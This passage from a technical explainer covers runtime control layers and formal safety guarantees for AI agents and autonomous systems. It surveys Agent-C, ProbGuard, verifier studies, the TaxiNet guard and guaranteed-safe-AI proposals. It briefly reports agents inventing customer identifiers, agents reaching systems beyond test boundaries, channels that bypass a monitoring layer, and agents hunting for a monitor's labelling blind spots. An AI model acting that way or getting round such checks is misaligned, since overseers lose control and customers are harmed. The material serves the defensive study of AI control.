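In tick 1 of the refund example, no continuation can help, because no later event can put a search before the order was read. After a limited number of attempts, Agent-C issues a harmless error message, which the model can read before its next attempt. Kamath and colleagues proved that every tool call the software releases keeps the record compliant. The algorithm releases a call only if the solver finds a solution, so a solver timeout blocks the call.

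Agent-C requires only that some continuation of the session would satisfy the rules, whereas a shield guards against everything the environment might do. Suppose an agent that unlocks an account must lock it again later, and the lock tool works only if a server responds. The solver permits the unlocking because the server might respond. If the server never responds, the session ends with the account unlocked. Agent-C then marks the session as having ended in error, and the proof of compliance for whole sessions doesn't cover that session.

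The proof also assumes that no other process changes the databases between the check and the call. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) studies guards against such changes and measures how often they block harmless actions.

With open models, Agent-C can discard part of a call, such as one argument, and let the model continue from there, but with commercial models it has to request the whole call again.

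### Forecasting violations

A control layer can also act before the agent proposes anything forbidden. ProbGuard, as Dantas and colleagues describe it, learns a Markov chain from records of earlier runs. The chain has a limited number of states and a fixed probability for each transition. During a run, ProbGuard tracks the current state and intervenes when the probability of a later violation exceeds a threshold.

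Suppose the shop's records show two states for the refund agent, calm conversation and dispute. From a calm conversation, 20 per cent of runs turn into a dispute and the rest end safely. From a dispute, 10 per cent lead to a violation, 40 per cent return to calm and 50 per cent end safely. If c is the probability of an eventual violation from a calm conversation and d is the probability from a dispute, then c = 0.2d and d = 0.1 + 0.4c, so c is about 2.2 per cent and d is about 10.9 per cent. With a threshold of 5 per cent, the layer would hand every dispute to a person.

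In household tasks, ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37 per cent, while the agent completed 80.4 per cent of its tasks. In simulated driving, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead, without false alarms. About a third of the unsafe behaviour in the household tasks remained, so forecasting can supplement a layer that blocks forbidden calls but can't replace it.

The forecast's accuracy depends on the records. By a standard statistical bound, estimating a single transition probability to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence takes about 18,400 observations of the state the transition starts from. A new version of the model may behave differently, and the builder then has to collect records again.

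False alarms are a problem for formal monitors too. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* cites a study in which monitors caught most attacks in recorded runs but also flagged 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. At that rate, a shop with 9,900 harmless conversations and 100 attacks would get about 2,900 false alarms.

### Letting the state machine direct the work

In the designs so far, the model chooses the next step and the layer can refuse it. In other designs, such as StateFlow for multi-step tasks, the state machine chooses the step and the model fills in the content. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (Bhavsar, Ereifej and Gurusami, 2025) presents RA-FSM, an assistant that answers questions about photonics, the technology of light-based devices.

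RA-FSM first has a model judge whether a question is relevant and ends the session if it isn't. A model then judges whether it can answer with confidence. If it can't, RA-FSM splits the question into parts, searches for documents on the uncertain ones and has the model judge its confidence again. After five unsuccessful rounds, RA-FSM answers with a warning that it didn't reach high confidence.

Whichever model this machine uses, every answer follows a relevance check and the search loop always ends. Ordinary code also rejects any citation to a document that the software did not retrieve in the same session. This rules out invented references, although a real document may still fail to support the sentence that cites it.

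Other properties depend on the model's judgement, because its confidence rating selects the next state. An overconfident model skips the search and answers directly. If a builder wants every answer to rest on a search, the graph must not contain a transition that bypasses it. In blinded comparisons, experts preferred RA-FSM's answers to those of Google's NotebookLM and of a single call to a GPT model, but the comparisons measured answer quality, not whether the agent followed a safety rule.

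### Results with formal rules

A layer that blocks every call would never break a safety rule, so a test also has to count completed tasks. The safe success rate is the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking a safety rule. If an agent completes 30 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 25 of those 30, its success rate is 30 per cent and its safe success rate is 5 per cent.

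Kamath and colleagues measured this rate, which they call utility, on τ-bench. In this benchmark, a language model plays a customer who contacts a shop or an airline, and the agent must follow a written policy. They used 115 shop and 50 airline tasks, and added 34 tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden.

With OpenAI's GPT-5, Agent-C raised conformance, the share of tasks without a violation, from 83.7 to 100 per cent, and the reported safe success rate from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, conformance rose from 77.4 to 100 per cent and safe success from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent.

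The conformance figures are averages over all 199 tasks, including the 34 adversarial ones. The overall safe success figures are harder to trace. In the separate results for GPT-5, the safe success rate rose from 71.0 to 73.6 per cent in the shop and from 38.0 to 42.8 per cent at the airline. Weighted by the number of tasks, it rose from 61.0 to 64.3 per cent, a smaller gain than in the overall figures. The gain in the shop is hardly larger than the variation between runs.

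The 100 per cent figure follows from the proof if the audit applies the same rules as the layer. In that case, it confirms that the software works as designed but can't reveal a mistake in translating the policy into rules. The agent also reported the customer's approval itself, through a tool added for this purpose, so a false report could satisfy the rules.

The comparison with other layers is more informative. The table gives safe success rates as percentages for three sizes of the open model Qwen3. DynaGuard is a language model that checks each tool call against the written policy.

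| Layer | Shop: 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters | Airline: 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3, 17.5, 25.5 | 12.0, 14.7, 17.3 |
| DynaGuard | 7.2, 8.4, 9.6 | 16.8, 24.0, 17.0 |
| AgentSpec | 29.4, 32.0, 37.4 | 26.7, 34.0, 38.7 |
| Agent-C | 42.1, 52.8, 53.3 | 39.3, 35.2, 35.8 |

Both layers with formal rules improved safe success in every case, even though AgentSpec only blocked calls. The language-model judge reduced safe success in all three shop tests. Agent-C had the best result in five of the six columns, and AgentSpec was slightly better for the largest model in the airline tests. Kamath and colleagues wrote the rules for both systems, so AgentSpec's developers might have got better results with it.

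These gains took extra time. With the largest Qwen3 model, an ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 with no control layer.

### The verifier tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) obtained much worse results on τ-bench in *The Verifier Tax*. They tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in 2,970 runs. In the design with the most safeguards, the same model planned the next step, wrote the tool call and verified the call against the policy, with different instructions for each role. If the verifier rejected a call, the model could try again. After three rejections in a row, the software executed the last proposed call anyway.

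For GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, the verifier intercepted 94.1 per cent of the calls that Sah and colleagues counted as non-compliant, but safe success stayed below 5 per cent in most settings.

| Model and domain | All successes without a verifier (%) | All successes with the verifier (%) | Safe successes without a verifier (%) | Safe successes with the verifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
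| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 25.3 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

In the table, the safe success rate (SSR) was already close to zero without a verifier, and the verifier either left it unchanged or raised it slightly. These results don't support Dantas and colleagues' summary that "Enforcement reduces SSR". Sah and colleagues use "verifier tax" for the overhead, which was 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

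Most violations in the shop involved identity. The models often made up identifying details instead of getting them from the customer, and the simulated tools sometimes accepted these details. An audit script found identifiers without a proper source in the logs of 93.7 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's shop runs.

The verifier intercepted 94 per cent of unsafe calls, yet nearly every run contained a violation. Forced acceptance after three rejections explains little of this, since it happened in only 28 runs. A likelier cause is that the verifier's instructions required it to approve every customer search, so it let through searches containing invented details. The interception rate presumably excludes these calls.

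The audit may also have been too strict. Its definition covers any identifier "not grounded in retrieved environment state". Taken literally, this includes an email address the customer has just typed in.

When the verifier did reject a call, the models rarely recovered. In each of the 28 runs with three consecutive rejections, all three rejections had the same reason, so more attempts would hardly have helped. Dantas and colleagues suggest that a rejection puts the model in a situation that was rare in its training, where it makes more mistakes, and that each mistake leads to more unfamiliar situations. They present this as an untested hypothesis.

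Sah and colleagues propose that ordinary code should reject any identifier that doesn't appear earlier in the session. The refund agent's layer could do this by comparing each identifier with the customer's messages and the tools' earlier results. This would block invented identifiers, but only a proper login can stop a customer from typing in someone else's email address.

### Why the two studies differ

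Model size doesn't explain the gap. Qwen3-8B, which is smaller than either model in the verifier study, reached 42 per cent in the shop with Agent-C and 11 per cent without any layer. At least three other differences matter.

The first is what counts as a violation. Agent-C's identification rule requires a successful search that returned the owner of the order, but it doesn't restrict where the search details came from. A run in which the agent guessed those details correctly would therefore count as safe under Kamath and colleagues' definition and unsafe under Sah and colleagues', so the two safe success rates aren't directly comparable.

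Agent-C also uses a different kind of checker, a solver that applies fixed rules to the full record and can look up facts such as who owns an order. Sah and colleagues' verifier reads text, keeps no separate record of the task's state, and shares the weaknesses of the model it checks. Kamath and colleagues tested DynaGuard on the same shop tasks as the formal layers, and its poor results suggest that this difference matters.

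Finally, the designs respond differently to a forbidden call. Agent-C discards it, lets the model generate another and executes nothing forbidden even if every attempt fails. The other design adds a criticism to the conversation but eventually lets the call through. Replacing calls may account for part of Agent-C's advantage over AgentSpec, though discarding only part of a call, rather than all of it, contributed little. When Agent-C requested whole calls from Qwen3-8B instead, safe success fell from 42.1 to 36.5 per cent on the shop tasks and from 39.3 to 36.7 per cent on the airline tasks, still well above AgentSpec's figures.

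### How certain the figures are

Dantas and colleagues used GRADE, a scheme from medicine, to rate the evidence in their 2026 review of 38 studies. Each claim starts at "high" and loses a level for each of four problems: weak studies, conflicting results, test conditions unlike real use, and too little data. "Very low" means that the true figure probably differs substantially from the reported one.

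Seven of the nine main claims received this lowest grade, including the verifier tax, the 100 per cent conformance of agents with formal rules, AgentProof's fast detection of defects and ProbGuard's early warnings. The two claims graded "moderate" are that no agent scored above 60 per cent on a broad safety benchmark and that language models write LTL formulas with valid syntax more than 90 per cent of the time.

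Even these ratings may be generous. GRADE normally starts observational studies at "low", but the reviewers started at "high" because benchmarks are better controlled. Had they started at "low", all nine claims would be rated "very low", because every claim, including the two rated "moderate", lost at least one level.

The grades apply to measurements, not proofs. The theorem that Agent-C releases only compliant calls doesn't depend on how many studies have tested it. But it doesn't show how many tasks the agent will still complete, so a builder has only the measurements to go on for that.

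Dantas and colleagues, whose supplementary search ran until 30 August 2026, report that no independent study has replicated the verifier-tax figures. Two newer benchmarks show a similar pattern under other conditions. In one, which covers websites, phones and simulated robots, the best agent completed fewer than 40 per cent of tasks while obeying all safety constraints. In the other, an agent designed for safety came much closer than ordinary agents to both completing tasks and staying safe. Neither benchmark tested a layer like Agent-C under the audit that Sah and colleagues used. Such a test would show how much of the gap between the Agent-C and Sah studies comes from the definition of a violation.

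## Judging how far the guarantee reaches

A proof about a control layer has the form "if these assumptions hold, this rule is never broken". Sales descriptions tend to leave out the assumptions, so an assessor should start by restoring them. For the warehouse cart, "the cart cannot hit anything" becomes "the cart stops before it reaches a stationary object if the sensor detects every stationary object within 4 metres, the brakes deliver at least 2 metres per second squared, the layer responds in every 100-millisecond tick, and the motor takes commands only from the layer". The full version makes it clear that the guarantee doesn't cover a person who steps out from behind a shelf.

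The assessor also has to read the rule itself, because no later check will catch a mistake in translating it from English. The assessor then has to test four assumptions.

| Assumption | Evidence to ask for | Sign of failure in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| The labelling function is right | Error rates on recordings that people have labelled, with misses and false alarms counted separately for each operating condition | A proposition that contradicts a second sensor, flips for a single tick or never changes |
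| The environment model covers what happens | The source of every number in the model, and a replay of recorded runs through it | A step that the model rules out |
| The layer answers in time | A proven worst-case execution time on the hardware in use, and a test in which the network hangs | Time stamps more than one tick apart |
| Every channel to the world passes through the layer | A list of everything the network can write to, and a test with the layer switched off | An effect in the outside world that the layer never released |

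### Labelling errors over time

Suppose the labelling function misses an obstacle in one tick per million, and errors in different ticks are independent. At 10 ticks per second, an hour has 36,000 ticks, so the probability of at least one error in an hour is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)³⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 3.5 per cent. Over an eight-hour shift it is 25 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is no higher than this, a tester needs about three million ticks without an error, which is 83 hours of correctly labelled recordings.

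Errors are rarely independent. For example, low sun can blind a camera for many ticks in a row. If the average rate stays at one in a million but errors come in bursts of 100 ticks, the chance of a burst in a given hour is only about 0.04 per cent. But each burst hides the obstacle for ten seconds, whereas a single missed tick delays the cart's reaction by a tenth of a second, or 30 centimetres of travel. The assessor should ask how long errors last as well as how often they occur.

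A second sensor helps if it fails at different times from the first. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that if two redundant components fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/n, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². Two independent sensors that each miss one obstacle in a thousand would both miss the same obstacle one time in a million. Fog may affect both sensors at once, though, so the builder should measure how often they fail together instead of multiplying their separate rates.

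An assessor can't find a missed obstacle in the layer's own log, because the log records the same wrong proposition that the safety automaton reads. The assessor needs an independent record, such as stored camera images or a record of pallet damage.

Error rates also help to set priorities. Suppose that in a given hour the labelling function fails with a probability of 3.5 per cent, the environment model with 0.5 per cent, and timing and channels with 0.1 per cent each. The probability that at least one assumption fails is at most the sum, 4.2 per cent, even if the failures are related. A perfect timing analysis would lower this bound only to 4.1 per cent, so the builder should improve the labelling function first.

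### A vision network on a taxiway

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculated how such errors affect a whole system. They studied an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line, and a controller then steers left, right or straight on. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

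The researchers replaced the camera and the 24-layer network with tables of probabilities rather than analysing them directly. They divided the distance into five classes and the heading into three, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions, and counted how often it reported each class for each true class. For example, the aircraft was heading right in 1,972 images. TaxiNet reported "right" for 1,017 of them, "straight" for 744 and "left" for 211, so the model uses probabilities of 51.6, 37.7 and 10.7 per cent. Together with simple models of the controller and the aircraft, these tables form a Markov chain. The model checker PRISM then calculates the probability that the aircraft breaks a rule within a given number of steps. For 30 steps, this took less than 0.1 seconds.

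They also added a guard that rejects an image if the values of certain neurons match a pattern associated with large errors. The system then takes another image, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. The guard accepted 82.1 per cent of the images. The table compares the two versions, in per cent. The last two rows are calculated from the published probabilities and the paper's controller, assuming, as the researchers do, that errors in distance and heading are independent.

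| | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Distance class correct | 62.4 | 65.8 |
| Heading class correct | 70.0 | 76.0 |
| Far-left position recognised | 25.4 | 30.3 |
| Far-right position recognised | 35.6 | 42.2 |
| Chance of leaving the taxiway in the next step when far left and heading left | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Chance of leaving the taxiway in the next step when far right and heading right | 17.2 | 11.1 |

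Analysis with PRISM confirmed that the guard makes both kinds of violation less likely. But the network is least reliable near the edges, where mistakes matter most. Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute its better performance on the centre line to training runs that mainly followed the line. A risk of 11 per cent in a single step is far too high for an aircraft, and measuring only average accuracy would have missed it.

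The calculation assumes that the images represent real operation, that conditions stay the same, and that errors in successive steps are independent. If rejections were independent, a rejection rate of 17.9 per cent would give ten in a row a probability of about 3 in 100 million. But if a dirty lens causes one image to be rejected, the next will probably be rejected too. Repeated rejections only cause an unnecessary stop. It is more dangerous if a shadow makes TaxiNet misread the heading in several accepted images in a row.

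Rare errors may be missing from the table. TaxiNet never placed the aircraft to the right of the line in the 398 images taken from the far left, so the model assigns this error a probability of zero. By the usual statistical bound, the true rate could be as high as 0.75 per cent. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the risk, but the calculation could not get beyond four steps within two hours, even when they left out all errors with a count of zero. In a smaller test, including these errors hardly changed the result.

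*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses a separate table for each environment condition. An average across conditions can hide a bad one. If a network errs in 1 per cent of daytime images and 20 per cent of night images, and 90 per cent of the test images are from daytime, its average error rate is 2.9 per cent, although an aircraft that taxis at night still faces a rate of 20 per cent.

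### Events the environment model leaves out

Software can test an environment model against recorded runs by checking, for every step from state s with action a, whether the next state is in T(s, a), the set of successors the model permits. A single step outside that set proves the model wrong, but finding none only limits how often the model can fail.

A monitor can also detect wrong numbers before an accident. In the car with the braking backup, the margin m = g − v²/(2B), which is the gap minus the calculated braking distance, should stay constant during full braking. Suppose the brakes deliver only 4 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 5. In the first tenth of a second from 20 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 1.98 metres, but the calculated braking distance shrinks by only 1.58 metres. The margin therefore falls by 40 centimetres, which the monitor can report at once.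 The car may already be too close to stop by then, so the builder should also check the logs of harmless braking manoeuvres for a falling margin.

A model that was right at first can become wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them. They also suggest that a million miles without a failure imply a failure rate probably below one per million miles. But a car with exactly that rate has a 37 per cent chance of completing a million miles without a failure. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is lower would take three million failure-free miles, with traffic conditions unchanged throughout.

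### Channels that bypass the layer

The last assumption, which security engineers call complete mediation, is that every action that can affect the world passes through the layer. A free-input proof covers anything the network sends to the layer, but nothing it sends elsewhere. In the cart, for instance, the network's computer may share a data cable with the motor controller and be able to send commands directly to the controller.

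Software agents usually have more channels. They may be able to open network connections, use stored passwords, write files that another program later runs, or send messages that persuade a person to act. One permitted tool can open many channels. If an agent may run scripts, the layer records one call, "run script", but the script can contact any computer the network allows. In 2026, AI agents in several tests reached systems outside their test boundaries, so even developers who try to contain an agent can leave a channel uncovered.

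The strongest evidence is a design in which only the layer can act. In the shop, only the layer would have the password for the payment service, and a firewall would block every connection not on an approved list. The assessor can switch the layer off and have the agent try each action on the list of channels. Every attempt should fail. If a refund still goes through, the agent has another route to the payment service.

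This test can miss a channel that nobody has listed, so the assessor should also compare the layer's log with the receiving system's records. If the layer released 1,000 refunds and the payment service paid 1,003, three refunds bypassed the layer. The agent must not be able to write to either record.

### What aviation standards ask for

ASTM F3269, a standard practice for run-time assurance in aircraft, describes the Simplex pattern. With this pattern, the builder can concentrate the evidence on the switch, the backup controller, and the assumptions behind both.

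A separate standard for developing the learned component itself is late. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has existed since 2019 and is writing it as ARP6983 / ED-324. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The committee's presentation to American regulators, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft and now gives 31 December 2026. The group plans a report on reinforcement learning, which many of the controllers in earlier sections use, for June 2027.

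The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, is also still working on its rules. It proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 (EASA, 2026). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation. EASA also publishes guidance in a concept paper, whose second issue dates from March 2024. A proposed third issue, which was open for comment until 12 August 2026, adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human intervention (EASA, 2026).

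EASA suggests questions that authorities can already put to applicants about the limits of the intended operation, how well the data represent it, whether the tests include abnormal conditions, and how the operator will notice when performance declines or the data change. These questions address the labelling function and the environment model, but none directly addresses whether the system can act through a channel that bypasses its monitor. An assessor should add that question.

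### Whether guarantees can extend to highly capable general systems

Some researchers want to use such guarantees to control AI systems more capable than people. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that mathematical proof is the only reliable way to do this, because even a superintelligent system cannot prove a false theorem. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard. A checker for MetaMath, a formal language for mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python. They propose hardware that checks a proof of compliance before carrying out an action. An untrusted AI system could supply the proof, since an invalid one would fail the check.

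They apply this to the case of terrorists using AI to design and release a virus. The design software would reject any design without a proof that it is safe for humans, and DNA synthesis machines and drones would also not run without proofs. This would be complete mediation across several industries, and it would work only if no one could build or buy a synthesis machine without the check.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a wider family of methods called guaranteed safe AI. Each method needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that relates the AI system to both. The guarantee may be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that bound that approaches the right value as computing time grows. They argue that tests alone cannot provide enough confidence, since users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of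 evaluation. They cite bridges as a precedent, because about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced failures to below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison supports theory over trial and error, but an AI system, unlike a bridge, might search for weaknesses in the calculations behind its guarantee.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a programme to test these ideas. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes its aim as a "gatekeeper" that keeps an autonomous AI system within agreed limits. Advanced AI models would help experts write the world model, search for proofs and train a network that is easier to verify. People would audit the world model, and a verified program would check the proofs. The programme's modest first goal was a demonstration in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity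 grid. After feedback on the first version of the plan, Dalrymple also allowed estimates that are correct only in the limit, which makes the goal easier to achieve but weakens the guarantee.

The main objection, which Dickson raised in 2024, is the difficulty of modelling the physical world. Proving that a DNA design is safe for humans would require a model of everything the resulting molecules might do in a human body. Nobody has such a model, and faster proof search would not produce one.

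Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can be deliberately pessimistic and include more possible effects than will occur. But a pessimistic model of the human body might rule out almost every new molecule. A builder can sometimes avoid this problem with a simpler rule, such as requiring a synthesis machine to produce only sequences that an authorised biologist has signed. Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware could check the signature without any model of the body. However, the proof would show only that the biologist had approved the sequence, so safety would depend on the biologist's judgement.

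Some harms are also hard to express as a rule. An agent can mislead a customer with a series of true statements, and ordinary code cannot evaluate the proposition "the customer has been misled". A language model could serve as the labelling function, but its errors would be more dangerous than those of the cart's sensor. A capable agent, or a person using it, might search for the rare cases that the model mislabels, whereas an obstacle doesn't search for cases that the sensor misses. The model's average error rate would then be a poor measure of the risk.

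Tegmark and Omohundro set aside requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and propose starting with precise ones, such as that nobody gains access to a computer without valid credentials. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password still satisfies this rule. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that harm and causation are hard to define formally, and suggest using several specifications at once or a probability distribution over them. Either approach protects against a mistake in one specification, but not against a harm that all of them omit.

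A builder can avoid naming every harm by listing what the system may do and forbidding the rest. For an electricity grid, the list might contain a few hundred switches and the permitted range of each generator. A general assistant restricted to such a list loses much of its generality. Dalrymple's plan allows for a large loss of usefulness. He argues that countries and companies might agree to use superhuman AI only with quantitative guarantees if the necessary research took less than 15 years and the guaranteed systems delivered more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI along the way.
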